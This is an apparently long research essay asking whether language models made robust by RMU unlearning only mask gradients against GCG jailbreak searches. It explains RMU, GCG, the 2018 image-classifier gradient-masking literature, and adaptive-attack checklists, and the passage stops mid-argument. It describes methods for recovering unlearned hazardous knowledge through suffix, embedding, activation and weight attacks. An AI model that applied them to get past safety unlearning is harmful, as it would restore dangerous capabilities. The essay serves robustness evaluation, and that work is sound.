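# Is the adversarial robustness of unlearned language models an artifact of gradient masking?

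## How noise-based unlearning works and how it is attacked

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge. Interest in it grew out of privacy law and the wish to delete particular records from a model. Safety researchers later applied it to large language models to protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusal to answer dangerous questions. Developers train models to refuse these questions, but the models still have the knowledge to answer them, and people keep finding new jailbreaks. If developers could remove the knowledge, jailbreaks could not extract it.

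Noise-based unlearning pushes a model's internal representations of a forbidden topic towards random vectors, so that the model produces nonsense when the topic comes up. The best-known method is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* together with a test of hazardous knowledge. On the biology part of that test, the open chat model Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% before RMU and 31.2% after it. Guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues also attacked a larger RMU-treated model with GCG, a standard automated jailbreak, and the attack failed.

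When GCG fails against an unlearned model, the knowledge may be out of reach, or the attack may only have lost its signal. GCG chooses which prompt edits to try using gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would change the output. A defence can spoil those gradients while every prompt that would have worked still works. Security researchers call this gradient masking, and they have been wary of it since 2018, when several defences for image classifiers turned out to do little more than hide the gradient.

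### The test and the training texts

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 four-option questions on biology (1,273), cybersecurity (1,987) and chemistry (408). A public benchmark that asked how to build a weapon would be dangerous, so the question writers kept to knowledge that leads to, is closely related to, or forms part of the dangerous knowledge. They withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after RMU, which is decent evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for dangerous knowledge, at least in biology.

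The evaluation software compares the scores the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the highest as its answer. A model that would refuse or print gibberish if asked to write out its answer is still graded on a letter, so refusing is not enough to produce a low test score. Li and colleagues interpret a low test score as a sign that the model probably lacks what a malicious user needs. They are more cautious about a high one, since a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a plan. Their interpretation of a low score holds only if the score would stay low under attack.

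RMU trains on a forget set, which contains the knowledge to be removed, and a retain set, on which the model should behave as before. For biology, the forget set consists of biomedical papers from PubMed, including those that the question writers had used. The WMDP questions themselves are not used in training. The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also prepared a retain set of general biology papers, but RMU worked better when the two sets had little in common, because training on similar texts risked reteaching the model the forgotten material.

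Unlearning also damaged Zephyr-7B's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell by only one point, from 58.1% to 57.1%. But its score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level expected from guessing.

### What RMU changes inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Zephyr-7B. Each layer uses a token's list and the lists of earlier tokens to compute an update, which it adds to the token's list. The updated list is called the token's hidden representation, or its activations, at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token. Later tokens in a prompt cannot change the representations of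 earlier ones, which will matter for the attacks.

RMU picks one layer and fine-tunes the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $h(t)$ is the activation of token $t$ at the chosen layer of the model being trained, and $h_0(t)$ is the same activation in a frozen copy of the original model. The text $x_f$ comes from the forget set and $x_r$ from the retain set. $L_f$ and $L_r$ are their lengths in tokens, so both terms are averages over tokens.

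The forget term is the squared distance between the activations on hazardous text and a target point, $c\,u$. The vector $u$ has length one, and $c$ sets the target's distance from the origin. Li and colleagues drew the entries of $u$ at random between 0 and 1 before training and then kept it fixed, so training pushes the activations on every hazardous token towards the same point. The direction of $u$ is not fully random, because all its entries are positive. Two independent draws have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, compared with near zero for unrelated directions. The retain term is the squared distance between the current and original activations on harmless text, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

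For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues used layer 7 with $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1{,}200$. They updated only the MLP weights in layers 5, 6 and 7. The MLPs are where they think the model's knowledge is stored.

The length of the activations seems to matter more than their direction. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards the representation a novice might have, until its designers found that it worked by making activations longer and that a random direction worked just as well. But *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) reports that the effect depends on the layer. With $c$ fixed at 6.5, RMU works on layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr-7B, where activations on the forget set start out shorter than the target. From layer 11 on, they are already longer than the target, the forget term does not converge, and the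 method has little effect.

Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, compared the activations of Zephyr-7B with and without RMU on hazardous prompts. The activations diverged abruptly at the output of layer 7, where those of the RMU model also grew sharply in length. Arditi and Chughtai describe this as the model injecting a large vector of "junk" in hazardous contexts and otherwise doing nothing. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, liken RMU to a step function because once a hazardous concept appears, the distortion affects every later token in the prompt.

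This fits the training loss, because neither term involves an answer. A model could bring the loss close to zero by learning to recognise the topic and add a large fixed vector whenever it comes up, without changing any stored facts. Li and colleagues concede that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", given that it changes only three layers. But RMU may also remove some knowledge. Arditi and Chughtai suspect that the neurons that now write junk used to help with hazardous questions, in which case repurposing them destroyed some of what the model knew. Their preliminary experiments were inconclusive.

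Like RMU, RepNoise drives harmful representations towards noise. It is meant to make a model hard to fine-tune for harmful purposes.

### How GCG searches for a prompt

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The attacker appends a suffix of filler tokens to a question that the model refuses, then alters the filler until the model complies. Later work such as *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) still treats the fixed-length suffix as the standard form of the attack.

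The search needs a number to minimise. The attacker therefore chooses an opening for the reply, typically an affirmative phrase that repeats the request, and takes as the loss the negative log probability that the model produces it:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(\text{target opening} \mid x)$$

The bet is that a model which has begun to comply will carry on. Each round of the search then runs as follows.

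1. Write every suffix token as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, a one for the token now in place and zeros elsewhere. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to these vectors. For each position and each possible replacement, this gives an estimate of how far a swap would lower the loss.
2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ replacements with the best estimates.
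3. Draw $B$ single-token swaps at random from the shortlists, run the model on each of the resulting prompts, and record the actual loss.
4. Adopt the prompt with the lowest loss and begin again.

Zou and colleagues used a suffix of 20 tokens, $k = 256$, $B = 512$ and 500 rounds. Zephyr-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix has 640,000 possible single-token swaps in each round. The gradient is used to narrow these to 5,120, and the model then scores 512 of them, or 256,000 prompts over a full run.

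The gradient estimate is crude because it extrapolates linearly from the current token to a completely different one. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist candidates, then runs the model to choose among them by true loss.

Useless gradients therefore do not stop GCG. If they carry no information, the shortlist is arbitrary and GCG becomes a random search that tries 512 swaps a round and keeps the best. This is much slower, perhaps too slow for any realistic budget, but it can still make progress wherever some swaps are better than others.

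The search can fail more badly if the gradient misleads consistently, because the same poor tokens then fill the shortlist every round and the search never leaves them. It can also fail more badly if the loss is flat. If RMU sends every token of a hazardous prompt to nearly the same point, the later layers receive nearly the same input whatever the suffix, and all 512 candidates score alike. Dang and colleagues argue along these lines that GCG gets uninformative gradients from RMU models. However, their derivation assumes that the noise has already taken over the whole prompt, so it does not cover a prompt that keeps the noise from starting. A suffix is badly placed to do that because it comes after the hazardous words and cannot change their representations.

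Automated attacks often fail even on models with no special defence. Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, output exact harmful strings. Two earlier optimisers, PEZ and GBDA, failed on every string, while AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% and GCG on 88%. AutoPrompt and GCG are nearly the same algorithm, and both used the same $k$ and $B$ in this experiment. However, AutoPrompt picks one position in the prompt and then searches for a replacement token there, whereas GCG considers replacements at all positions at once. Testing Vicuna-7B only with PEZ would have led to the wrong conclusion that no prompt could produce those strings.

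### Three claims that a failed attack leaves open

When GCG fails against an RMU model, any of these could be true:

- The knowledge is gone, and the weights no longer hold it in any form.
- The knowledge is present, but no prompt brings it out.
- A prompt that brings it out exists, and the attack missed it.

Gradient masking is possible only in the last case, and even there the attack may have failed for another reason. It may have run for too few rounds, used a poor target phrase, or put the suffix in the wrong place.

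One working prompt refutes both of the stronger claims, at least for the knowledge it brings out. Failed searches never prove that no such prompt exists, because even a 20-token suffix from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about $10^{90}$ possibilities. To interpret a failed search, researchers have to look for indirect signs, and work on image classifiers supplied a list of them.

Tests with prompts written without an optimiser provide some evidence that RMU is robust. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, a 2025 workshop paper, tried simple prompt attacks on eight unlearning methods across three model families. Some of the attacks worked on a method called ELM, where adding Hindi filler text to the prompt recovered 57.3% accuracy, but RMU resisted them. These attacks use no gradients, so gradient masking cannot explain why they failed against RMU. However,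 they are weak, and a model that resists them may still fail against a better search.

How thorough unlearning must be depends on who can access the model's weights. Li and colleagues had in mind a company that keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model through an interface that shows only output tokens and their scores. That company needs only input-space robustness, which means that no prompt can elicit the knowledge, even if it remains in the weights. A developer who publishes the weights needs the knowledge to be gone from them. Łucki and colleagues apply a standard close to this stricter one. They consider unlearning to have failed if anyone can recover significant accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data that has little or nothing to do with the hazardous topic.

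Each claim may be true of only part of the knowledge. RMU may have destroyed some facts, left others in the model where no prompt can recover them, and left the rest recoverable by a well-designed search. Arditi and Chughtai lean towards a similar mixture, in which a shallow mechanism floods the model with junk and a deeper one keeps part of the knowledge inaccessible even after the junk is removed.

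### What the attacker may change

Attacks on unlearned models differ in how far into the model the attacker can reach, and a success means something different at each level.

| The attacker changes | Example | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | GCG | A prompt that brings the knowledge out exists |
| The input embeddings | Optimising the numbers that enter the first layer | The knowledge is present; a matching prompt may not exist |
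| The activations | Removing one direction from the hidden representations while the model runs | The knowledge is present in the weights |
| The weights | Fine-tuning, or deleting selected weights | The knowledge was present, unless the training data supplied it |

An attacker who writes embeddings directly has more freedom than one who writes prompts. A prompt can only supply embeddings that belong to tokens in the vocabulary, whereas direct embeddings can take any values, including ones that no text would produce. The attacker can also follow the gradient in small steps instead of jumping between tokens.

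An attacker may need more access to find an attack than to use it. GCG requires the full model to compute gradients, but it produces a string of text that anyone can paste into a chat window. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open models and then used them against commercial chatbots whose weights they had never seen. An attack on activations cannot be used through a chat window, because whoever uses it must control the machine on which the model runs.

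Results from weight-level attacks can be hard to interpret. If someone fine-tunes an unlearned model on virology papers and its virology improves, the model may have recovered old knowledge or learned it from the papers. Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model this way. Łucki and colleagues tried to avoid this by also fine-tuning on very small samples and on texts with minimal overlap with the hazardous topic, such as Wikipedia articles. Improvement after such training is hard to attribute to new learning.

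### Measuring recovery

Experiments start from different models and different baselines, so raw accuracy under attack is awkward to compare. The recovered share puts the results on one scale:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{accuracy under attack} - \text{unlearned accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{unlearned accuracy}}$$

Arditi and Chughtai report their results as the fraction of the performance gap between the original and unlearned models that an intervention closes. Zero means that the attack gained nothing, and 100% means that the model performs as well as it did before unlearning.

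The logit lens reads a model's hidden representations partway through the layers as if they were its final output, without changing the model. On the biology questions, Łucki and colleagues measured 64.4% accuracy for the original Zephyr-7B, 29.9% after RMU, and 31.8% when they read the RMU model's answers off the best layer with the logit lens. The recovered share of the lost accuracy is (31.8 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9), about 5.5%. An accuracy near 30% on 1,273 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so this is hard to tell from no recovery. To recover half, an attack would have to raise accuracy to roughly 47%.

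All three accuracies should come from the same experiment, because results vary between papers and prompt formats. Zephyr-7B with RMU scores 31.2% in Li and colleagues' paper, 28.8% in Dang and colleagues' and 29.9% in Łucki and colleagues'. In the last of these, the score rose to 31.7% when the questions were wrapped in the model's chat format. Noise also affects the recovered share more when unlearning causes a smaller drop in accuracy. On the cybersecurity questions, Łucki and colleagues measured a fall from 42.6% to 27.7%, less than half the drop in biology. One point of noise therefore moves the recovered share by about seven points in cybersecurity, compared with three in biology, so they drew their main conclusions from the biology questions.

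## Image classifiers in 2018: defences that only hid the gradient

An image classifier that labels a photograph correctly will often mislabel it after an attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Attackers usually make one with projected gradient descent. They compute how the classifier's loss changes with each pixel, move every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, pull the image back if it is too far from the original, and repeat this a hundred times or more.

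By 2018 the designers of new defences routinely tested them against such attacks, and many seemed to hold. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers claimed robustness even against an attacker who has the weights and knows how the defence works. Seven relied on spoiled gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, without distorting the images more than the designers had allowed.

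### Three kinds of useless gradient

Gradients shatter when a step of the computation has no usable slope. One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually changes none of the digits, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The designers also trained the classifier on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training, and reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

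Athalye and colleagues answered with a technique they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. They ran the real encoding whenever they evaluated an image, but when they computed the gradient they swapped in a smooth ramp that roughly follows the encoding's steps. If a defence puts a preprocessing step $g$ in front of a classifier $f$, and $g$ leaves the image nearly unchanged, the attacker can simply treat $g$ as the identity when computing the gradient:

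$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_y f(y)\big|_{y = g(x)}$$

This gradient is slightly wrong at every step, but over many steps it still leads to adversarial examples. Accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding keeps accuracy at 47%, so the encoding had made the classifier less robust.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. One defence resized each image to a random size and padded it at random before classifying it. Its designers got accuracy down to 32.8% with their best attack and dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws of the transformation $t$, a method called Expectation over Transformation:

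$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_x f(t(x))]$$

Accuracy fell to zero.

Gradients vanish or explode when the computation is very long, because the chain rule multiplies one derivative per step. Two of the defences, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, clean up each image with a long optimisation loop before classifying it. An attacker can avoid this loop with a change of variables, writing the image as $x = h(z)$ and searching over $z$. If $h$ is chosen so that the clean-up $g$ leaves its outputs unchanged, $g(h(z)) = h(z)$, the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop. Defense-GAN replaces an image with a similar output of an image generator, so $h$ can be the generator. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's outputs, which would defeat a perfect version of the defence. The real version reproduces those images imperfectly, which happened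 to protect it. A second attack, which replaced the clean-up with an approximation on the backward pass, succeeded 45% of the time.

The table gives the accuracy each defence retained. The rows are not directly comparable because the designers used different image sets and allowed different amounts of distortion.

| Defence | What it does | Type of gradient problem | Accuracy under the new attack |
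|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns pixel values into ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% (30% with adversarial training) |
| Input transformations | Compresses, crops or rebuilds the image | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images that lie at unusual distances from their neighbours | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | Stochastic | 0% |
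| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and borders at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a generator's output | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on adversarial examples | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on examples made against another model | None found | 15% |

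The published attack on stochastic activation pruning was tested on a faulty version of the defence. The defence's designers averaged its output over many runs, but Carlini left out the averaging when he re-implemented it. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, report that the attack does not work on the correct version. Even with more than 10,000 steps, it hit its target less than half the time. But images optimised against the same network without the pruning fooled the defended network 70% of the time, so adversarial examples still existed and the pruning only made them hard to find. When Dhillon and Carlini took gradients from the undefended network and checked every candidate on the defended one, the defended network's accuracy fell to 0.1%. An attacker who has the original model can try the same method against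 an unlearned one.

### Whether the terms fit RMU

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, define gradient masking as building a model that does not have useful gradients. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) explains that such gradients may be too small or too noisy, or may point the wrong way, whether or not the designer intended it. Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" only for the narrower case in which a defence's design necessarily causes the masking.

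RMU fits the broad term better than the narrow one. It adds no rounding, randomness or long loop. An RMU model has the same differentiable layers as the original and differs only in its weights, so if its gradients are flat, training made them that way.

The closest precedent is a training method called defensive distillation. Papernot and colleagues found that a simple gradient attack failed when they computed it directly on a distilled classifier, but worked when they computed the adversarial images on an ordinary substitute model and then gave them to the distilled classifier. They suspect that distillation shrinks the gradients around the training points, while the substitute's gradients stay large enough for the attack to use.

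Training can also produce misleading gradients that are not flat. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied a classifier trained on attacks that take a single gradient step. Its average gradient was larger than an ordinary classifier's, 0.17 against 0.10, but the loss curved so sharply around each image that the gradient was a poor guide. One-step attacks computed on the classifier itself caused a 26.6% error rate, while attacks computed on a different network caused 36.3%. Training had rewarded the classifier for making its own training attacks weak. RMU doesn't train on attacks, so it has no such reward, and any flatness is a side effect of pushing activations to a fixed point.

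Masking can occur even in models with no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ordinary classifiers of ballot marks whose gradients were computed as exactly zero, because the models were so confident that the true gradients were too small for the computer's number format to represent. RMU is unlikely to cause this problem, since Dang and colleagues found that it makes models less confident about the tokens they generate.

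Dang and colleagues attribute RMU's robustness to something close to gradient masking. They write the activations on a hazardous prompt as $cu + \epsilon$, the fixed target plus a small error. Since $cu$ does not depend on the prompt, they conclude that the gradient approaches zero as $\epsilon$ shrinks. This does not quite follow, because the gradient depends on how fast the error changes from one input to the next, and even a small error can change fast.

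Flat gradients would not prove masking, because the loss could be flat over every possible prompt, in which case no adversarial prompt would work and the robustness would be real.

### Five warning signs and their equivalents for prompts

Athalye and colleagues list five kinds of behaviour that suggest masked gradients. Each is a comparison that should come out a certain way if the attack works properly. The right-hand column gives the equivalent for unlearned language models, where the attacker edits tokens and success means recovering knowledge.

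| Warning sign in an image classifier | Equivalent in an unlearned language model |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | A suffix chosen from one gradient computation recovers more than one refined over hundreds of rounds |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | A search without gradients, or a prompt optimised on the original model, recovers more than GCG |
| Unbounded attacks do not reach 100% success | An attacker who can write any embeddings still cannot restore the original accuracy |
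| Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients do not | Random suffixes recover knowledge that GCG misses |
| A larger distortion bound does not raise success | Longer suffixes, or freedom to place the added tokens anywhere, do not help |

The designers' own results for thermometer encoding contained one of these signs. Images made to fool another network cut the classifier's accuracy to 67%, while attacking the classifier directly cut it only to 80%.

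For GCG, comparing one step with many is the least informative of the five tests. An attacker who keeps the best suffix found so far can never end up with a higher loss after more rounds, so the comparison has to use the number of correct answers. If that number stalls while the loss keeps falling, the choice of loss is a more likely cause than gradient masking.

The random-search test is easy to run on GCG. A researcher can draw the candidate swaps from the whole vocabulary instead of the gradient's shortlist, leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged, and check whether the attack does worse. *Keep It Real* (2025) ran a similar test on an image defence and found that replacing the gradient with random noise left the attack about as effective, which suggested that the defence's apparent robustness came from gradient masking.

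With language models, though, gradient-guided attacks can do worse than brute-force search even when the gradient isn't masked. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) tested two attacks older than GCG, called ARCA and GBDA, on GPT-2, a small model with no defences. The researchers first used brute force to find prompts that made the model produce a very unlikely token, then ran the attacks to find any prompt with the same effect. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. The comparison favours brute force because the test included only cases it had already solved, but both attacks still failed in most cases even though a working prompt existed.

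If random search beats GCG on an RMU model, that is therefore weak evidence of gradient masking by itself. A fair test would also run both searches on the original model, with the same prompts and target text, and check whether GCG's advantage over random search shrinks after unlearning.

The budget test also works differently for token suffixes. A higher distortion bound still allows every altered image that the lower bound allowed, so a well-functioning attack cannot do worse. But a 40-token suffix cannot reproduce a 20-token one, because there is no blank token to fill the remaining places. An attack may therefore do worse with a longer suffix, so the attacker should try several lengths and keep the best.

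### What should count as a success with unlimited freedom

An attack on an image classifier must eventually succeed if the attacker can change the image without limit, because they could replace the picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. If it still fails, the attack is flawed.

Giving an attacker the same freedom over a language model's embeddings makes the attack too powerful to be a useful test. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* also covers models that accept images, which they convert into embeddings and process alongside the text. The researchers optimised the pixels to make all four models they tried produce chosen toxic phrases, with a 100% success rate. Because the attacker had supplied the phrases, this showed that the attack could control the output, but not what knowledge the models contained.

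Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. An attacker who optimises separate embeddings for each WMDP question towards the correct letter could score 100% on a model that never learned any biology, because the information would come from the answer key. To test for knowledge, the attacker has to optimise a single perturbation on one set of questions and then measure accuracy on held-out questions.

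Some evaluations of unlearning come close to this. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports attacks constrained to be universal. One of them perturbs the model's activations only on the fixed sentence that introduces every biology question, so it cannot give the model a different hint for each question. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) optimises a prefix on a sample of WMDP questions, then scores it on the full biology or cybersecurity set. The full set includes the sampled questions, so part of any gain could come from fitting them. Excluding them from scoring would rule this out.

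Held-out questions matter for random search too. The standard error on the biology questions is about 1.3 points, so if 1,000 random prefixes only reshuffled the model's guesses, the best one would still beat the average by about four points by chance.

Even with held-out questions, an unbounded attack on an unlearned model can fail because the knowledge is gone, so researchers need another way to check that the attack works. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022) modify a defended image classifier so that every test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example, then count how many the attack finds. For one defence, the attack in the original evaluation found 4% of these examples. After they fixed how the attack handled some layers and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, it found all of them.

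A similar check for RMU would be to train the model so that the noise switches off whenever a secret phrase appears in the prompt, then see whether the attack finds that phrase or another that works. This would be a harsh test of the attack, because one arbitrary phrase could be much harder to find than an ordinary weakness.

### What a convincing evaluation requires

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues conclude in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that designers should try as hard as they can to break their own defence, because failed attacks cannot prove it sound. Running well-known attacks with default settings is not enough, because their inventors tuned them on other models. Designers have to ask why their defence might stop an attack, then change the attack to get around it. This is called an adaptive attack.

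Carlini and colleagues add a long checklist. Much of it carries over to prompts:

- State what the attacker knows and may change.
- Double the number of steps and confirm that success does not rise. For GCG with its usual settings, this means going from 500 rounds to 1,000.
- Run the same attack on a similar model without the defence and confirm that it works there.
- Try at least one attack without gradients, and one transferred from a model as close as possible to the defended one.
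- Publish the code and the weights.

One recommendation from Carlini and colleagues, to count an image as broken if any attack fools the classifier on it, does not carry over to four-option questions because it would reward guessing. If six attacks each produced an independent random answer, at least one would be correct 82% of the time.

Adaptive attacks can also be poorly designed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used known techniques to circumvent all thirteen defences they studied. The defences came from leading conferences, and nearly all had been published with an adaptive evaluation. Often the designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues found no single attack that would have worked on all thirteen, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

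One of their recurring complaints is that an attack can minimise its loss perfectly and still fail, if a low loss does not imply success. GCG's usual loss is open to this objection when the target is an unlearned model, because it rewards an opening phrase that agrees to help, and an RMU model could produce that phrase and then continue with gibberish.

Tramèr and colleagues often did better by making an adversarial input imitate the internal state of a normal one. One defence reportedly detected 71.4% of adversarial images by checking how noise changed the classifier's scores. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and the detection rate fell to 17%. When they also averaged over the noise, it fell to zero. The natural equivalent for attacking RMU is a prompt that makes the unlearned model's activations match those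 of the original.

Another of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masked its gradients on purpose. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so the loss surface has small plateaus with sudden jumps between them, and the gradient describes only the current plateau. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 random points around each image and cut accuracy from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. If RMU behaves like a step function, it may have plateaus too. GCG could jump between them, but only with token swaps on its gradient-based shortlist.

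The designers of k-Winners-Take-All took the failure of transferred attacks as strong evidence that their defence was robust. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because even the best transferred attacks usually succeed less than half the time and need a source model very similar to the target. Failure is therefore weak evidence of robustness, though success is good evidence of masking. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) broke twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks, and repeated the call for strong adaptive attacks when testing language models.

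The five signs remain useful for catching bad evaluations. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examines an image defence whose misleading original evaluation would have been exposed by two existing tests for gradient masking. But passing such tests does not show that a defence is sound. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might miss some cases, yet other researchers later treated passing it as proof of soundness.

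Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside a classifier, hides the gradient but shows none of the five signs. In one experiment, the noise raised a network's accuracy under projected gradient descent from 50.9% to 60.6%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than that of the network without noise.

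RMU adds no fresh noise when the model runs, so this remedy does not apply to it, but the gap in the checklist is still relevant. Each sign compares one attack with another, and a defence that weakens gradient attacks by ten points can leave all five comparisons looking normal. If unlearning only slowed GCG down, GCG could still beat random search and gain from longer suffixes, even though an attacker who ran it for longer would extract the knowledge.

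## The first claim: a gradient-guided attack fails against RMU

Li and colleagues tested whether RMU withstands jailbreaks by running GCG, a gradient-guided attack, on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The attack failed on both. Dang and colleagues took this as evidence of strong robustness and developed a theory to explain it. Two questions are too few to support that conclusion, and the theory is missing an intermediate step.

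### Two questions for Yi-34B

Li and colleagues used Yi-34B, an open chat model with about five times as many parameters as Zephyr-7B. RMU had cut the model's score from 75.3% to 30.7% on the biology questions and from 49.7% to 29.0% on the cybersecurity questions. For this model, they steered the activations at layer 15 and used a much larger target, with $c = 300$ instead of 6.5.

They took one question from each subject and reworded it slightly so that the original Yi-34B refused to answer. They also removed the four answer options, because GCG needs a target reply several tokens long. The biology question asked how to make influenza A significantly more virulent, and the target was "To make influenza A more virulent". The cybersecurity question asked how to overwrite part of an object's memory in a 2020 version of the Safari browser, and its target also restated the request. GCG optimised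 a 20-token suffix for each question.

Against the original model, GCG succeeded on both questions in under 50 rounds. The RMU model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 rounds, which took more than seven hours on an A100 GPU. GCG also failed within 2,500 rounds on the same two questions against CUT, an earlier version of RMU.

The researchers read each output to judge whether the attack had extracted the correct answer. Their standard for the original model was low. In the published excerpt, it answered the biology question by saying that one would have to alter the virus's genetic makeup so that it infects people more effectively and causes severe disease, which is close to a definition of "virulent". The run on the original model therefore shows that GCG can overcome a refusal, but it is weak evidence that GCG can draw out expert knowledge from any model.

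The comparison is also uneven because the attack only had to overcome refusal in the original model. In an RMU model, it also has to overcome noise in the activations, which remains even if the model agrees to help.

The attack failed in both attempts, but at the usual 95% confidence level its true success rate could still be as high as 78%. Li and colleagues carefully describe the experiment as qualitative and its result as "a signal towards the resilience of RMU". In their introduction, however, they make a stronger claim, that adversarial attacks cannot recover the unlearned knowledge.

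The two attacks on the RMU model also failed in different ways. The reply to the cybersecurity question matched none of its target. The reply to the biology question opened with the first four words of the target, "To make influenza A", and then broke down. If the suffix produced those four words, GCG was reducing its loss, and the attack failed after the opening. But the words also echo the question, so the model might have started that way without the suffix. Running the RMU model on the question alone would settle this.

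Li and colleagues had a second reason to think that RMU does more than hide knowledge. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct answer from the model's activations. After training on half of the WMDP questions, the probes at every layer did only slightly better than guessing on the other half. Gradient masking cannot explain this, since a probe doesn't search for a prompt.

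However, the probes read activations from ordinary prompts, in which the noise has already set in. The early layers may not contain a readable answer yet. When Łucki and colleagues applied the logit lens to the original Zephyr-7B, correct answers became readable only at layer 19, well after the layer that RMU steers. A probe could therefore fail because the model has lost the knowledge or because the noise stops the later layers from retrieving it. A prompt that kept the noise from starting would distinguish between these explanations.

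### The vanishing-gradient argument

The derivation that Dang and colleagues give for GCG's failure, sketched earlier, runs as follows in full.

1. Suppose RMU has worked well. Then every token of a hazardous prompt has the activation $h = cu + \epsilon$ at the steered layer, where $\epsilon$ is a small error.
2. The later layers, written $g$, turn this activation into an output, from which the attacker computes the loss $\mathcal{J}$. The loss is therefore $\mathcal{J}(g(cu + \epsilon))$.
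3. Neither $c$ nor $u$ depends on the prompt, so $\mathcal{J}(g(cu))$ is a constant and its derivative with respect to any token is zero.
4. As unlearning becomes more accurate, $\epsilon$ goes to zero, and so does the gradient of the whole expression.
5. GCG takes its shortlist from this gradient, so it cannot find good swaps.

If the derivation is right, GCG's failure is hardly evidence that no working prompt exists.

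The third step is sound, but the others need more support.

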